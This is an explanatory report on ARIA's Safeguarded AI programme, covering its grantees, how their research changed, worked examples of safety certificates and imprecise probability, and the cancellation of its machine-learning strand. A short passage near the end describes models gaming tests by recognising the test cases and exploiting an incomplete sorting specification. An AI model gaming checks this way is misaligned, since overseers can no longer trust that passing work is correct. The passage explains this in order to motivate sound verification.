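David Jaz Myers of Topos Research UK and Matteo Capucci, an independent researcher, proposed work on double categories, which are mathematical structures with two kinds of connection. One kind joins systems through a shared boundary, as when two electricity networks exchange power. The other relates a detailed system to a simpler version of it. In a double category, simplifying two networks and then joining them gives a simplification of the joined network, so an engineer can reason about the parts separately. Myers planned to apply this to systems, and Capucci to specification languages.

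Filippo Bonchi of the University of Pisa proposed ways to measure how differently two systems behave. For example, if the engineers assumed the backlog rises with probability 0.25 and the true probability is 0.26, such a measure could help them judge how much the error matters.

The researchers in probabilistic programming study programs that make random choices. The meaning of such a program is all the results it might give and their probabilities. Sam Staton of Oxford proposed applying an account of probability based on category theory to safe AI. Vineet Rajani and Dominic Orchard of the University of Kent proposed new "types", which are labels that a computer checks before running a program. Their types would include quantities that might, for example, limit a program's expected running time.

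The verification projects are closest to the certificates in Dalrymple's plan. The danger score for the repair crews proved only that the backlog was unlikely to reach ten. Mirco Giacobbe proposed similar certificates for temporal logic, a language for statements about what happens always, eventually or repeatedly. Such a certificate might prove that, with at least a given probability, a crew eventually repairs every broken line. Ekaterina Komendantskaya and Robert Atkey proposed a quantitative logic. Ordinary logic treats a neural network that slightly exceeds a limit the same as one that far exceeds it. A quantitative logic can score the first network higher, and engineers can train a network to improve its score.

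Gogioso, at the company Hashberg, proposed to reduce the computing needed for calculations about neural networks. Checking a network involves multiplying many large arrays of numbers, and the order of the multiplications can greatly change the amount of work. For example, if three arrays measure 10 by 1,000, 1,000 by 10 and 10 by 1,000, multiplying the first two and then the third takes 200,000 small multiplications. Starting with the last two gives the same answer but takes 20 million.

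In one of the two concurrency projects, Kavvos proposed using "event structures" as world models. These record which events must come before others and which rule each other out. For example, a green light at one end of the bridge rules out a green light at the other. In the other project, Nobuko Yoshida of Oxford proposed a way to specify protocols for independent processes that involve chance. A protocol is the set of rules for what each process sends and to which other process.

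Vanessa Kosoy's project applies learning theory, the mathematics of proving what a learner can achieve, to AI safety. Fernando Rosas of the University of Sussex proposed building world models with computational mechanics, which groups together all histories that lead to the same predictions. With the repair crews, for instance, how the backlog reached four doesn't affect the predictions, so an engineer can keep the number and discard its history.

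### How many leaders were new to AI safety?

Kosoy is the only project leader who had definitely published on AI safety (preventing harm from very capable AI) before 2024. Dalrymple cites her 2021 work with Alexander Appel on the mathematics of uncertainty. Up to 21 of the 22 projects therefore had leaders new to the subject, although some of those leaders may have written about it in work Dalrymple didn't cite.

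If AI safety is defined more widely to include proofs about neural networks and learned controllers, at least three more projects had leaders with experience in the field. Abate had worked on FOSSIL, Giacobbe had co-written the 2020 paper on neural Lyapunov functions with Abate and others, and Komendantskaya had contributed to the 2023 work towards a verified proof checker for neural networks.

ARIA brought many people from other fields into AI safety, but few into the mathematics that the programme used. A Petri net specialist who designs a Petri net language for ARIA, for example, has a new reason for the work and new colleagues, but needs little new mathematics. This fits Kyle Myers's finding that scientists mostly apply for grants close to their existing topics. Rosas and David Corfield, a philosopher who proposed a project on applied category theory, may have come from more distant fields.

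Twelve of the 22 titles don't mention AI, machine learning, neural networks or world models. "Monoidal Coalgebraic Metrics", for example, could be the title of a paper at a theoretical computer science conference. If these leaders were relabelling old research to please a funder, they would probably have mentioned AI in more of the titles. But a plain title can also mean that the research would have happened in much the same form anyway.

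### Nine names in the bibliography

The nine theory leaders whose earlier work Dalrymple had cited wrote or co-wrote 11 of the thesis's 58 references.

| Leader | Earlier work cited in the thesis | Subject of the ARIA project |
|---|---|---|
| Abate | A newer version of FOSSIL, the certificate software (2023) | Formal certification of AI agents |
| Hadzihasanovic | Finding patterns in higher-dimensional diagrams (2023) | Petri nets |
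| Komendantskaya | A checker for proofs about neural networks (2023) | A logic for verified machine learning |
| Kosoy | Mathematics of uncertainty for AI safety (2021) | Learning theory for AI safety |
| Master | Generalised Petri nets (2020) | Categorical programming |
| David Jaz Myers | String diagrams for double categories (2016) and a draft textbook on systems (2023) | Double categories for systems |
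| Silva | A logic for proving that programs are correct or incorrect (2023) | Automated reasoning about randomised distributed systems |
| Staton | Probabilistic programming, and a wiki page on combining kinds of uncertainty (both 2023) | Categorical probability for safe AI |
| Zanasi | String diagrams for a method of differentiation (2021) | String diagrams for random processes |

One explanation is that ARIA wrote the theory call around people it already had in mind. Dalrymple asked, in a question prepared for the December 2023 workshop, how several diagram languages were related. He named six examples, and four of them were the work of Zanasi, Hadzihasanovic, Myers and Master. Applicants could propose projects on the workshop questions, so these four researchers were very well placed to answer this one.

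The Birmingham meeting, where Staton and Giacobbe both gave short talks, supports the same conclusion. The participants divided into groups, and Dalrymple hoped that each group would agree on a problem that one or a few students could tackle in 3 to 24 months, which is about the size of a theory project. He reported an emerging consensus that systems and specifications should each have a double category, and ARIA later funded projects on both. ARIA published a seven-page summary of the meeting in the interest of "fair, open and transparent competition", but reading it was a poor substitute for attending the two days of discussion, especially as applicants had so little time to write a proposal.

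The other explanation is that Dalrymple knew the relevant literature, and the people who wrote it were well qualified to continue it. Very few people work on double categories of dynamical systems, and it would have been strange to plan this programme without citing them. None of the theory leaders contributed to the other 47 references. Thirteen projects went to leaders he hadn't cited, such as Kavvos, Rosas and Radu Calinescu of the University of York. Being cited didn't guarantee a project either. Jamie Vicary's diagrams were among the six examples, and Dalrymple cited two papers by the Austrian group that developed reach-avoid certificates, but neither Vicary nor that group leads a theory project.

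We can't choose between these explanations without knowing who applied and was rejected, and ARIA publishes only the winners. If ARIA funded most of the cited applicants and rejected most of the others, familiarity probably helped, though the cited applicants might also have written better proposals.

Both explanations are probably partly right. ARIA was open about picking the first members of a community, as a programme director trying to start one normally would. The overlap counts against any claim that the programme originated the theory, because the people it funded had already produced much of the starting material. It counts less against the claim that ARIA assembled a community. Many of the category theorists already knew one another, as did Abate and Giacobbe, but the two groups had less reason to meet.

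There is also some evidence that the question attracted researchers before any theory team had a grant. Dalrymple reported that by March, people around the programme had already identified the improved mathematics of uncertainty that the workshop participants had asked for in December. Some of those present may have been hoping for a grant, however.

### Who won the other grants?

The sociotechnical strand drew on quite different people. Of the six teams that ARIA lists, four are at specialist institutes and foundations outside universities:

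- Cullen O'Keefe of the Institute for Law & AI leads a project on AI systems that follow the law.
- Joe Edelman and Ryan Lowe of the Meaning Alignment Institute are trying to build a field around better formal models of society.
- Alex Petropoulos of the Centre for Future Generations is studying how organisations that develop advanced AI could use AI in their own governance.
- Aviv Ovadya of the AI & Democracy Foundation is working on ways for the public to deliberate about what AI systems should do.

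The other two teams are at universities. Giacobbe shares his project on privacy-preserving verification with Pascal Berrang, also at Birmingham, and Yang Zhang of CISPA, a German information security centre. Markus Brill of the University of Warwick proposed using social choice theory, the mathematics of voting, to combine people's preferences about safety.

Brill's problem can be harder when a specification covers several issues. Suppose five districts disagree about the limit on the yearly chance of a blackout. If each district prefers limits closer to its own, the middle limit would beat any other in a majority vote. But if the specification also covers the price of electricity and who loses power first, there may be no option that beats all the others, and the result can depend on the order of the votes.

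Several of these teams came from organisations that, as their names suggest, already worked mainly on the risks and governance of AI. The sociotechnical strand therefore largely funded people who were already in AI safety, whereas the theory strand brought mathematicians into the field.

Researchers at the University of Oxford lead two of the nine applications teams. For one of them, Thomas Morstyn, who works on power systems, and Jakob Foerster, who works on machine learning, proposed to coordinate the millions of electric vehicles, heat pumps and batteries that Britain's grid will have to handle. Each device would learn to make its own decisions while cooperating with the rest. Grid operators haven't adopted this technique because it lacks safety guarantees. The team set out to write safety specifications, a graded series of test problems and software for comparing solutions.

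Yoshida leads the other Oxford team with Dave Parker. They proposed using probabilistic models and PRISM, an existing set of verification tools, to check AI systems that analyse and automate business processes. Yoshida therefore has one project in theory and another in applications, and could test her mathematics on a practical problem.

The start-up HASH also works in two strands. It has existed since 2019, its founder Dei Vilkinsons told ARIA (2026), and its software turns an organisation's scattered data into a connected map of facts and processes. ARIA's funding gave HASH a new use for this existing software. HASH took on the pharmaceutical supply chain project and the design of an interface for the programme's tools. In its own account of the programme, HASH says it leads the interaction strand.

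Less is known about the infrastructure strand. ARIA's page of funded projects lists every theory team, but for infrastructure it describes only the funding call. This gap matters because the infrastructure awards were the most likely to create new jobs.

### Where the theory teams work

British universities lead 13 of the 22 theory projects. Oxford has three and UCL has two, one of which Silva shares with Cornell University in the United States. The other eight are spread across Britain, from Edinburgh to Bristol. Three more are at universities abroad, one in Pisa and two in Tallinn. Tallinn has as many as UCL, which suggests that ARIA was willing to fund a specialism wherever it was strong.

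The remaining six projects are outside universities. Capucci and Corfield are independent researchers, Gogioso works through his company, and Kosoy works through the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, a non-profit in Israel. One of the last two projects is at Topos Research UK. Jade Master and Zans Mihejevs lead the other, on categorical programming, at the Glasgow Lab for AI Verification (GLAIVE).

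If people founded these last two organisations because of the programme, that would be stronger evidence of a new research area. Their names make this plausible, because Topos Research UK shares a name with the Californian institute whose work Dalrymple started from, and GLAIVE's full name nearly describes what ARIA wanted. But ARIA doesn't give their founding dates or say whether they depend on its money. The programme probably created them if they were registered after the call opened and have no other funder, but if they existed earlier, they would be more like HASH.

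A new organisation would also be a mixed sign. It might employ people who could not have done this research in a university department, where they would have had to teach and apply for other grants. But it might close when the programme ends in 2027, whereas a professor who loses a grant keeps their job.

### Who is missing?

No AI company appears on ARIA's lists of theory and sociotechnical teams, although Dalrymple's workflow starts from a frontier model and companies make nearly all of those. Google DeepMind, a leading AI laboratory, has its headquarters in London.

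The theory list is also missing several of the strongest groups in formal methods, including the Austrian group, the teams behind seL4 and CompCert, and the developers of Lean. Seshia, the first author of *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, doesn't lead a project, and neither do Cambridge or Imperial College London.

There may be ordinary reasons for this. ARIA wanted the community to be centred in the UK, and a theory grant was too small to interest a large laboratory. A well-funded group had little reason to spend time on a shared language for someone else's programme. Some of these groups may have applied and been rejected, and their former students may be working on the funded teams.

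The theory strand had many researchers who could define a language for world models, but few who had trained a large AI system to use such a language. Bengio advised the programme and Foerster joined an applications team, but most of the machine-learning expertise was supposed to come from the strand that ARIA cancelled.

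## Did the funded researchers change what they work on?

Most of the theory leaders already knew the mathematics that ARIA wanted, so a grant was more likely to change their questions than their methods. ARIA's first theory awards were due in July 2024, so the money can't have caused results published by then, although the thesis and the workshops might have.

The table compares six projects with what their leaders did before.

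| Leaders | Before ARIA's grants | Since then, or planned | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capucci and David Jaz Myers | How to connect models of systems (Myers) | How to connect proofs that the systems are safe | Redirected |
| Giacobbe | Certificates for programs and controllers | Certificates for more kinds of requirement, and for hardware | Continued |
| Staton | The mathematics of programs that involve chance | The same, where some probabilities are unknown | Partly redirected, but before the grant |
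| Komendantskaya and Atkey | Checking proofs about neural networks (Komendantskaya) | A logic for stating what a network should do | Probably continued |
| Kosoy | Mathematics for AI safety | Learning theory for AI safety | Probably continued |
| Rosas | Complex systems | World models | Unclear |

Six cases are too few to show what the typical grantee did. The leaders chose to apply, so they probably already had some interest in the subject. There is also no comparison group of rejected applicants. A leader who changed topic may have done so because of ARIA or because of the rapid progress of AI, which led many other researchers to change topic in the same years.

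### Joining safety proofs together

The clearest change is in the work of Capucci and Myers, who had separate ARIA grants. Their 2026 paper, *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, acknowledges both grants and partly answers the question from the December 2023 workshop about combining safety proofs for the parts of a system.

This question matters for large systems. Suppose ten electricity networks exchange power and each can be in 1,000 states. Together they have 10^30 possible states, far too many to check. Checking each network separately would cover only 10,000 states, but it wouldn't be enough, because each network's safety depends on what its neighbours do.

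In 1985, the computer scientist Amir Pnueli proposed a way round this called assume-guarantee reasoning. Each part has an assumption about what it will receive and a guarantee about what it will send out. The assumption for one network might be that its neighbour never draws more than 50 megawatts. If the neighbour's guarantee is that it draws at most 40, the two are compatible.

Capucci and Myers apply this to Moore machines. A Moore machine has a state, an update rule that turns the state and an input into the next state, and a view that turns the state into an output. To certify one, an engineer has to prove two things:

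- If the present state is safe and the input meets the assumption, the next state is safe.
- If the present state is safe, the output meets the guarantee.

This works even when two networks depend on each other. If both are safe now, both guarantees hold, so each network's assumption about the other holds too. Both will therefore be safe at the next step and every later step.

The paper's main idea is that these two proofs have almost the same form as the machine. The update rule turns a state and an input into a new state, and the first proof derives a fact about the new state from a fact about the old state and a fact about the input. The second proof matches the view in the same way. A machine with its safety proof is therefore another Moore machine, built from sets whose safe members are marked. Category theorists already had general rules for wiring Moore machines together, and Capucci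 and Myers show that these rules also work for wiring the proofs together.

They obtain two proof rules, which match the two kinds of connection in a double category. The composition rule certifies the whole system if every part has a certificate and the wiring respects the assumptions and guarantees. The substitution rule extends a certificate for a simple model to a detailed one. For example, one model of the repair crews might only count the waiting jobs, while another also records each job's address. If the two models always agree on the number of jobs, a proof that the number stays below ten in the simple model also applies to the detailed one.

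#### From yes-or-no safety to stability

Capucci and Myers then extend the method to Lyapunov functions, the energy-like scores that engineers use to prove that a system settles down. An undisturbed marble in a bowl only loses energy. If somebody keeps nudging the bowl, engineers want to know that small nudges cause only small movements, and that the marble settles again once the nudging stops. Eduardo Sontag introduced this property in 1989 as "input-to-state stability". To prove it, an engineer finds a score that falls faster the larger it is, and that a disturbance can raise only by a limited amount.

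An invented example shows what happens when two such systems are joined. Let x be how far one network's frequency is from normal, and let a be an outside disturbance, so that x changes at the rate a − x. A second network's deviation is y. The first network disturbs the second, so y changes at the rate x − y. The engineer looks for a combined score:

1. She scores the first network x². This changes at the rate 2x(a − x), which is never more than a² − x².
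2. She scores the second network y², which by the same argument never rises faster than x² − y².
3. She adds the two. The total never rises faster than a² − y², but x² has cancelled out, so she has no proof that the first network settles.
4. She tries again with y²/2 for the second network, which never rises faster than x²/2 − y²/2. The total now never rises faster than a² − x²/2 − y²/2.

The second total works. If the disturbance stops, the total falls to zero. If the disturbance never exceeds 0.1 in either direction, the total eventually falls to about 0.02 or less, which keeps the first network within about 0.14 of normal. The engineer found this limit from one fact about each network and one fact about how they connect.

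In her first attempt, the connection used up all of the first network's tendency to settle. In her second, it used half. Capucci and Myers call the amount used "slack" and show that the slacks add up as more systems are connected. The whole system is stable if the connections leave enough of this tendency unused.

The paper's worked example joins two stable systems in series, and Sontag had already published a proof that the combined system is stable. Capucci and Myers add a single algebra that covers this case along with ordinary Moore machines and systems that involve chance. The paper contains no software or experiments, and they leave practical use to later work, so a company that runs a power grid could not use it yet.

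#### Did the grant cause it?

David Jaz Myers's earlier work was about connecting the systems themselves. In 2021 he published a paper on double categories of open dynamical systems, and he had been writing a textbook on the subject. In May 2025, ten months after ARIA's decisions were due, he gave a talk about connecting the certificates, according to the abstract of *A double operadic approach to assume-guarantee reasoning* (2025). He was applying the same tools to a new question, a small step like those Kyle Myers found in biomedicine.

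The acknowledgements are perhaps the best evidence that the programme connected people. Capucci and Myers, who are category theorists, thank the verification researchers Giacobbe and Diptarko Roy, his regular co-author, as well as the philosopher David Corfield, another ARIA grantee. Researchers in category theory and verification had little reason to meet before the programme. Their conversation has affected what Capucci and Myers intend to prove next, as they plan to extend their rules to the supermartingale certificates that Giacobbe and Roy helped to develop.

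But the same thing might have happened without ARIA. Capucci and Myers credit James Fairbanks, whose data format Dalrymple had cited, with suggesting that Myers work on Lyapunov functions. They also cite two 2025 papers in which Aaron Ames, Joe Moeller and others developed a categorical theory of Lyapunov functions. So other people were combining the same two subjects at about the same time, and ARIA may have sped up this paper without being necessary for it.

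### Certificates for events that must keep happening

Giacobbe's ARIA project, "Supermartingale Certificates for Temporal Logic", has almost the same description as a result he published before ARIA chose its grantees. *Stochastic Omega-Regular Verification and Control with Supermartingales* (Abate, Giacobbe and Roy, May 2024) presented the first supermartingale certificate for a class of requirements that includes all of linear temporal logic.

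An engineer might want to prove that the repair crews clear the backlog again and again, however long the system runs. Abate and colleagues handle requirements of the form "either A happens only finitely often, or B happens infinitely often". Engineers can translate any statement in linear temporal logic into a set of such requirements.

The certificate is a score that is never negative and has to behave as follows on average:

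- When A happens without B, the score falls by at least some fixed amount.
- When B happens, the score may rise, but by no more than some fixed amount.
- At all other times, the score doesn't rise.

For the crews, let A mean that jobs are waiting and B that none are. Suppose the backlog no longer has an upper limit and the run never ends. The number of waiting jobs is a simple certificate. While jobs are waiting, the number rises by 1 with probability 1/4 and falls by 1 with probability 3/4, so it falls by 1/2 per step on average. When none are waiting, a new job arrives with probability 1/4, so the number rises by 1/4 on average. If the crews stopped clearing the backlog, the number would keep falling by an average of 1/2 per step forever, which is impossible because it can't go below zero. The crews therefore clear the backlog infinitely often, with probability 1.

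Earlier certificates could prove that a system reaches a goal, avoids a danger, or meets some condition infinitely often, but not every combination of these. Abate and colleagues also wrote a prototype program that finds the certificate and a suitable controller together. The program works only for systems whose average behaviour has a fairly simple formula, which excludes much of what a large neural network might do.

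In 2021, the same three researchers had published on learned proofs that randomised programs finish. They wrote *Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates* (2025) together, and in July 2026 they presented a further paper on certificates with Sergey Ichtchenko, according to the references in *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026). The question, the method and most of the researchers stayed the same. The latest work may be somewhat more theoretical, since the 2021 and 2024 papers appeared at a conference on computer-aided verification and the July 2026 paper at one on logic in computer science.

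Giacobbe did apply the method to a new area, computer hardware, with two researchers at Amazon Web Services and a colleague at Birmingham. *Neural Model Checking* (Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues, 2024) trains neural networks to serve as certificates for circuits. The network learns a score from random runs of a circuit. The score must never rise, and it must fall each time the circuit does something it is allowed to do only finitely many times. A solver then checks every possible step and supplies counterexamples for further training, as in Giacobbe's 2020 work on Lyapunov functions.

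They tried this on 194 standard problems. With any time limit under five hours, their program solved on average 60% more of them than ABC, a leading academic tool, and 11% more than the best commercial tool. This is impressive for a prototype, because companies have spent decades improving the older methods.

The paper came out in October 2024, about three months after ARIA's decisions were due, so the work probably began before the grant. ARIA made software and hardware verification its priority a year later, so it moved towards Giacobbe's topic on hardware more than he moved towards ARIA's.

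Researchers without a theory project soon extended the 2024 certificate, which proves that something happens with probability 1. But engineers often need to know whether it happens with probability at least, say, 0.99. *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (Henzinger, Mallik and colleagues, May 2025) gives a certificate for this. Their co-author Đorđe Žikelić had helped to develop reach-avoid certificates in Austria.

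Abate, Giacobbe and Roy had released their own paper on quantitative certificates the month before. Since two groups published on the same next step within weeks of each other, somebody would probably have taken that step without ARIA. Giacobbe's work therefore looks like a productive line of research that continued with another funder.

### When nobody knows the probabilities

Staton had long studied the mathematics of programs that make random choices. In 2017, for example, he published a paper on higher-order probability with three colleagues, including Ohad Kammar, who later led another ARIA project. Liell-Cock and Staton's *Compositional imprecise probability* (2024) considers the case where some of the probabilities are unknown. This is the Knightian uncertainty that Dalrymple wanted world models to include, and the paper cites his thesis and *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*.

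The difficulty is combining known and unknown probabilities. Suppose a storm is equally likely to hit the north or the south of a region. A repair crew is stationed in one of the two, but nobody knows which one or how likely each is. Nothing connects the crew's location with the storm.

If a program sets the crew's location before the storm's, the crew is in the right place with probability exactly 1/2, wherever it is. If the program sets the storm's location first, then under the older mathematics the crew's location can depend on the storm's. The crew might then always be in the right place or always in the wrong one, so swapping two unrelated lines of the program changes the probability from exactly 1/2 to anything from 0 to 1, which is useless as an answer.

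The participants in the December 2023 workshop had asked for a theory without this fault. Liell-Cock and Staton's solution uses "graded monads", which label each step of a program. The labels can record which unknown choices a step uses, so a choice doesn't depend on something unrelated just because of where it appears in the program.

The paper first appeared in May 2024, before the grants, so ARIA's research money can't have been the cause. ARIA's thesis and meetings may have influenced it, because Staton spoke at the Birmingham meeting in March, but he had already worked on combining kinds of uncertainty in 2023. The paper also cites two papers on similar mathematics by Filippo Bonchi and colleagues, one from 2019, and Bonchi became an ARIA grantee too. So several future grantees were already working on closely related questions, and the programme seems to have made this one more prominent.

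A later paper, *Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely* (2026), does acknowledge ARIA's funding. It builds on Liell-Cock and Staton's approach and comes with software that anyone can download. The software works with "credal sets", which are sets of probability distributions, any of which might be the true one. For example, if engineers know only that the backlog rises with a probability between 1/4 and 1/3, the credal set contains every distribution in that range. The paper also uses gradients, which show how a small change in one number would affect the answer.

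The paper thanks the "ARIA Safeguarded AI community" for discussions, which is further evidence that the meetings were useful. It also acknowledges support from an Oxford scholarship, the European Research Council and the US Air Force's research office. With four funders, it is hard to tell what each one made possible. ARIA may have paid for the application of an existing theory, or for part of a doctorate that would have produced the same software anyway.

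### Logic, learning theory and complex systems

The other three verdicts in the table are provisional, because they depend on the projects' titles and on what the leaders had done before.

Komendantskaya had worked on checking proofs about neural networks, and her project with Atkey is about the logic in which people state what a network should do. The two problems are close, and both belong to the verification of machine learning. A quantitative logic, which scores how well a network meets a requirement, raises some new questions, such as what "and" should mean, but a theorist could work on them for a year without leaving her field. Suppose a network scores 0.9 for keeping a car's speed down and 0.4 for keeping its distance. If "and" takes the lower score, the result is 0.4, and training the network to drive more slowly won't improve it. If "and" multiplies the scores, the result is 0.36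 and improving either score raises it, but stating the distance rule twice would lower that rule's score from 0.4 to 0.16.

Kosoy had published mathematics for AI safety before the programme began, and the title of her project, "Learning-Theoretic AI Safety", doesn't suggest a new direction. If the grant had an effect, it was probably to let her do more of this work, or do it sooner.

Rosas may have redirected his work or only relabelled it. Computational mechanics already groups together all histories that lead to the same predictions, so a specialist could call the result a "world model" without changing the theory. But his project is also about combining models at several levels of detail. If he has worked out when a simple model preserves a safety guarantee about a detailed one, he has answered a question that is new to the subject. The project's title alone isn't enough to tell which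 he did. None of the six projects is a clear case of relabelling.

### How the category theorists describe it

Capucci and Hadzihasanovic both discussed their work with Natalie Wolchover for the Quanta Magazine column *Can the Most Abstract Math Make the World a Better Place?* (2026). Neither is quoted as saying that ARIA changed his mathematics. Capucci calls it "fundamental technology that we can deploy in so many situations", which suggests that he sees AI safety as one of several uses for a general method. His paper with Myers fits this reading.

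Wolchover traces the wider applied category theory movement partly to a 2011 blog post by the mathematical physicist John Baez, who wanted mathematics that could help people understand the living world. More than 100 mathematicians have since joined it. She lists an annual conference, a journal and an institute as well as the British programme. The field therefore had most of the features of a research area independently of Safeguarded AI, though its members still felt marginal, and Capucci told her it was "a bit true" that nobody liked them.

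Researchers in that position may benefit from a large public programme that needs their subject, even if they go on proving similar theorems, because it gives them a reason to talk to engineers and a better answer to sceptical colleagues. Comparing papers wouldn't reveal this benefit, and two people in a magazine column are too few to show how many grantees felt it.

### The seven closed projects

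In August 2026, ARIA listed 15 of the 22 theory projects as active and seven as closed. The closed projects were those of Gogioso, Kammar, Kosoy, Master and Mihejevs, Silva, Yoshida, and Zanasi. The list doesn't include reasons. A project could have closed because the team had finished the work it promised, because ARIA had decided against a second year, or because the researchers had left for other work.

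The budget makes it plausible that many of these projects ended after the first year. ARIA planned to spend about a third less on theory in the second year, if its figures for both years exclude tax. If seven of the 22 projects closed, that would also be a reduction of about a third. Divided among the other 15, the second year's £1.9 million would have given each about £127,000, close to the first year's average. The turn to cybersecurity is a less likely cause, because ARIA announced no changes to the contracts, funding or objectives of the theory and infrastructure teams when Ammann became director.

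The closures changed the mix of fields only a little. Seven of the nine category theory projects and four of the five verification projects were still active, but only two of the four in probabilistic programming were. Kosoy's, the only theory project whose leader came from AI safety, was among those closed. Even if familiarity with Dalrymple, the director, helped applicants win grants, it doesn't seem to have helped them keep their funding. Four of the nine projects whose leaders he had cited were closed, compared with three of the other 13.

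The closure of Kammar's project on the core representation was perhaps the most surprising, though he may have finished the work and passed on the results. Yoshida, who led another closed project, also leads an applications team in the programme.

### Shared results and outside users

The theory teams had until September 2026 to define their common language, but ARIA hasn't announced a finished version on its programme page. ARIA says it is still "building and testing" the wider set of tools.

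It is easier to find smaller signs that some teams were starting to use one another's ideas. *Nondeterministic Behaviours in Double Categorical Systems Theory* (2025) cites ARIA's thesis, David Jaz Myers's textbook and Liell-Cock and Staton's paper on unknown probabilities, and it thanks Myers for comments. The paper, which brings together the theory of systems and the theory of uncertainty, appeared about seven months after ARIA's grant decisions were due. Capucci and Myers also planned to use Giacobbe's kind of certificate.

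But some links between grantees are older than the programme. Staton and Kammar were already co-authors in 2017. Silva co-edited the proceedings in which Abate, Giacobbe and Roy published their 2021 paper. ARIA is more likely to have created the links between category theory and certificates than the links among people who already attended the same conferences.

Outsiders have used the grantees' theorems, but in the best example, Henzinger and colleagues extend a result from before the grants. The software for unknown probabilities is public, but that doesn't mean anyone outside the programme relies on it.

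Earlier software from applied category theory suggests that adoption may be slow. Baez and the epidemiological modeller Nate Osgood spent several years working with colleagues on StockFlow, a program for building models of epidemics from smaller parts. Osgood teaches it to his students, but Wolchover reports that it has not yet spread among epidemiologists. Hadzihasanovic told her that potential users ask how long it would take to rebuild their models, and that this is "a big investment before you can reap the benefits". ARIA is counting on AI agents to do most of that rebuilding.

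## Why did ARIA cancel the machine-learning strand and turn to cybersecurity?

ARIA originally planned to pay one organisation to train AI systems for this kind of work. It set aside £18 million, nearly a third of the programme's budget and more than three times what it planned to spend on theory. In November 2025, it announced that it would not award the money to anyone.

### The non-profit that ARIA wanted

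In August 2024, ARIA began looking for potential founders for the organisation. Its *Request for Expressions of Interest* (2024) described a single British non-profit, either new or affiliated to an existing laboratory or company. ARIA expected the organisation to find at least one other funder before the programme ended. ARIA also wanted a board whose only mission was to ensure that the organisation developed and released its technology in the service of society.

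The non-profit would have been much more secretive than the theory teams, who had to publish openly. ARIA wanted it to protect its trained models, and even most of its algorithmic ideas, from leaks. ARIA expected most inventions to remain trade secrets because people could misuse the technology. An AI system that finds a good plan for preventing blackouts could also find one for causing them if somebody gave it a different specification.

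ARIA hoped to offer planning grants by the end of 2024, but the call opened in April 2025. It offered £1 million in total to up to five teams, each with one or two full-time people, who would have three and a half months to write a research plan and design the organisation. Anyone could then compete for the £18 million, with or without a planning grant. Teams that missed the first deadline could send a shorter proposal until 17 August and meet the programme's staff, including Bengio, but would get no money.

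The winner was to spend 2026 and 2027 developing AI for four tasks in the gatekeeper workflow: writing world models, reasoning about models too large for exact calculation, checking plans against the safety specification, and training controllers.

ARIA hoped this would disprove a common objection to the gatekeeper, which is that even if somebody could write a real-world safety specification, training an AI system to provably meet it would cost too much to be competitive. Dalrymple's case for an international agreement depended on answering this objection.

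ARIA already knew that general-purpose AI might overtake the winner of the £18 million. Applicants would have to measure how well existing tools performed on each task and predict how much of any later improvement would come from AI progress in general.

### How the selection ended

DevelopmentAid's *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025) listed the larger call in June 2025, with a budget of £18 million. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple recounts telling Ammann and ARIA's chief technology officer, as the 1 October deadline approached, that he would more likely than not select "zero successful teams". The technology officer asked why they didn't stop at once, an option that hadn't occurred to Dalrymple. They called the chief executive, who agreed.

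ARIA published this account on 28 November, but Dalrymple says applications were about to close when they had the conversation. If the deadline hadn't moved, ARIA probably decided around the beginning of October.

ARIA writes on its funding page that the planning phase paid for "up to 5 teams", but doesn't name them or say what happened to their plans. The plans would be useful because they might show whether qualified people were willing to found such an organisation, and how much they expected to add to what AI companies were doing anyway.

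The applicants had some grounds for complaint. ARIA had warned them in April that it might fund nobody, but the reason it gave was that it might not have enough confidence in any of the teams. It actually cancelled the strand because it had come to value the work itself less. A founder who had spent the summer recruiting engineers and designing a board couldn't have changed that by writing a better proposal. But the planning phase limited the loss. ARIA had offered at most £1 million for it, and would have wasted far more if it had paid for two years of research that soon became unnecessary.

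### Would the capabilities have arrived anyway?

Dalrymple stopped the strand mainly because he now expected many of the needed capabilities to arrive soon "by default", without ARIA's money. He said every frontier model over the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected. He also pointed to measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models.

METR estimates the length of the software tasks that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), which Ammann cites, METR put this at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic released both models in 2025. METR later reduced its figures for recent models by up to 20%, but that would still leave more than a fourfold increase.

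This is good evidence that AI was improving quickly at software, but the four tasks were not all software tasks. Dalrymple's argument is strongest for finding proofs. The cybersecurity call cites a 2025 test in which researchers gave off-the-shelf models 12,504 formal specifications and asked them to write programs with proofs. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language designed for verification, but on 27% of those in Lean.

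The argument also works fairly well for world modelling. A general-purpose model that reads research papers and writes code should get better at drafting mathematical models, although people would still have to notice omissions, such as the tired cyclist.

The argument is weakest for training controllers. AI companies have strong commercial reasons to improve coding, but much less reason to train a controller for an electricity grid and prove a limit on its probability of failure. Better coding assistants would make this work cheaper, but somebody would still have to choose the grid, obtain the data and run the experiment. ARIA could have cancelled the large award and offered a smaller one for this task alone.

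Ammann writes that the £18 million went to the programme's tools instead. If AI companies will improve their models anyway, there is a good case for funding tools those models can use. Dalrymple thought the companies might also train new models on the tools, because a proof checker gives feedback that is hard to cheat. A proof has to cover every case, whereas a model that only has to pass ten tests might write a program that recognises those ten cases.

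This doesn't stop a model from exploiting a bad specification. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. The specification should also require the output to contain the same items as the input. The checker can't detect that this requirement is missing, so a company that trained models in this way would need good specifications as well as a good checker.

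### The end of the physical demonstrations

Early in 2026, ARIA also cancelled the second phase of the applications strand. Under the earlier timetable, it would have chosen two to four areas from the first phase in July 2026, and the teams would have delivered usable products or real pilots by the end of 2027. ARIA let the first-phase projects run to their planned end and considered extending a few that had made exceptional progress.

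ARIA's stated reason concerned how companies sell access to AI. Most let customers type whatever they like to a general-purpose model. ARIA had wanted to demonstrate a safer service, in which a customer might describe a supply chain and receive a plan with a proof, without dealing directly with the powerful model that found it. This would matter most if companies were still deciding whether to release their most dangerous models openly. ARIA had hypothesised that companies might hold such models back, but it concluded that events had disproved this.

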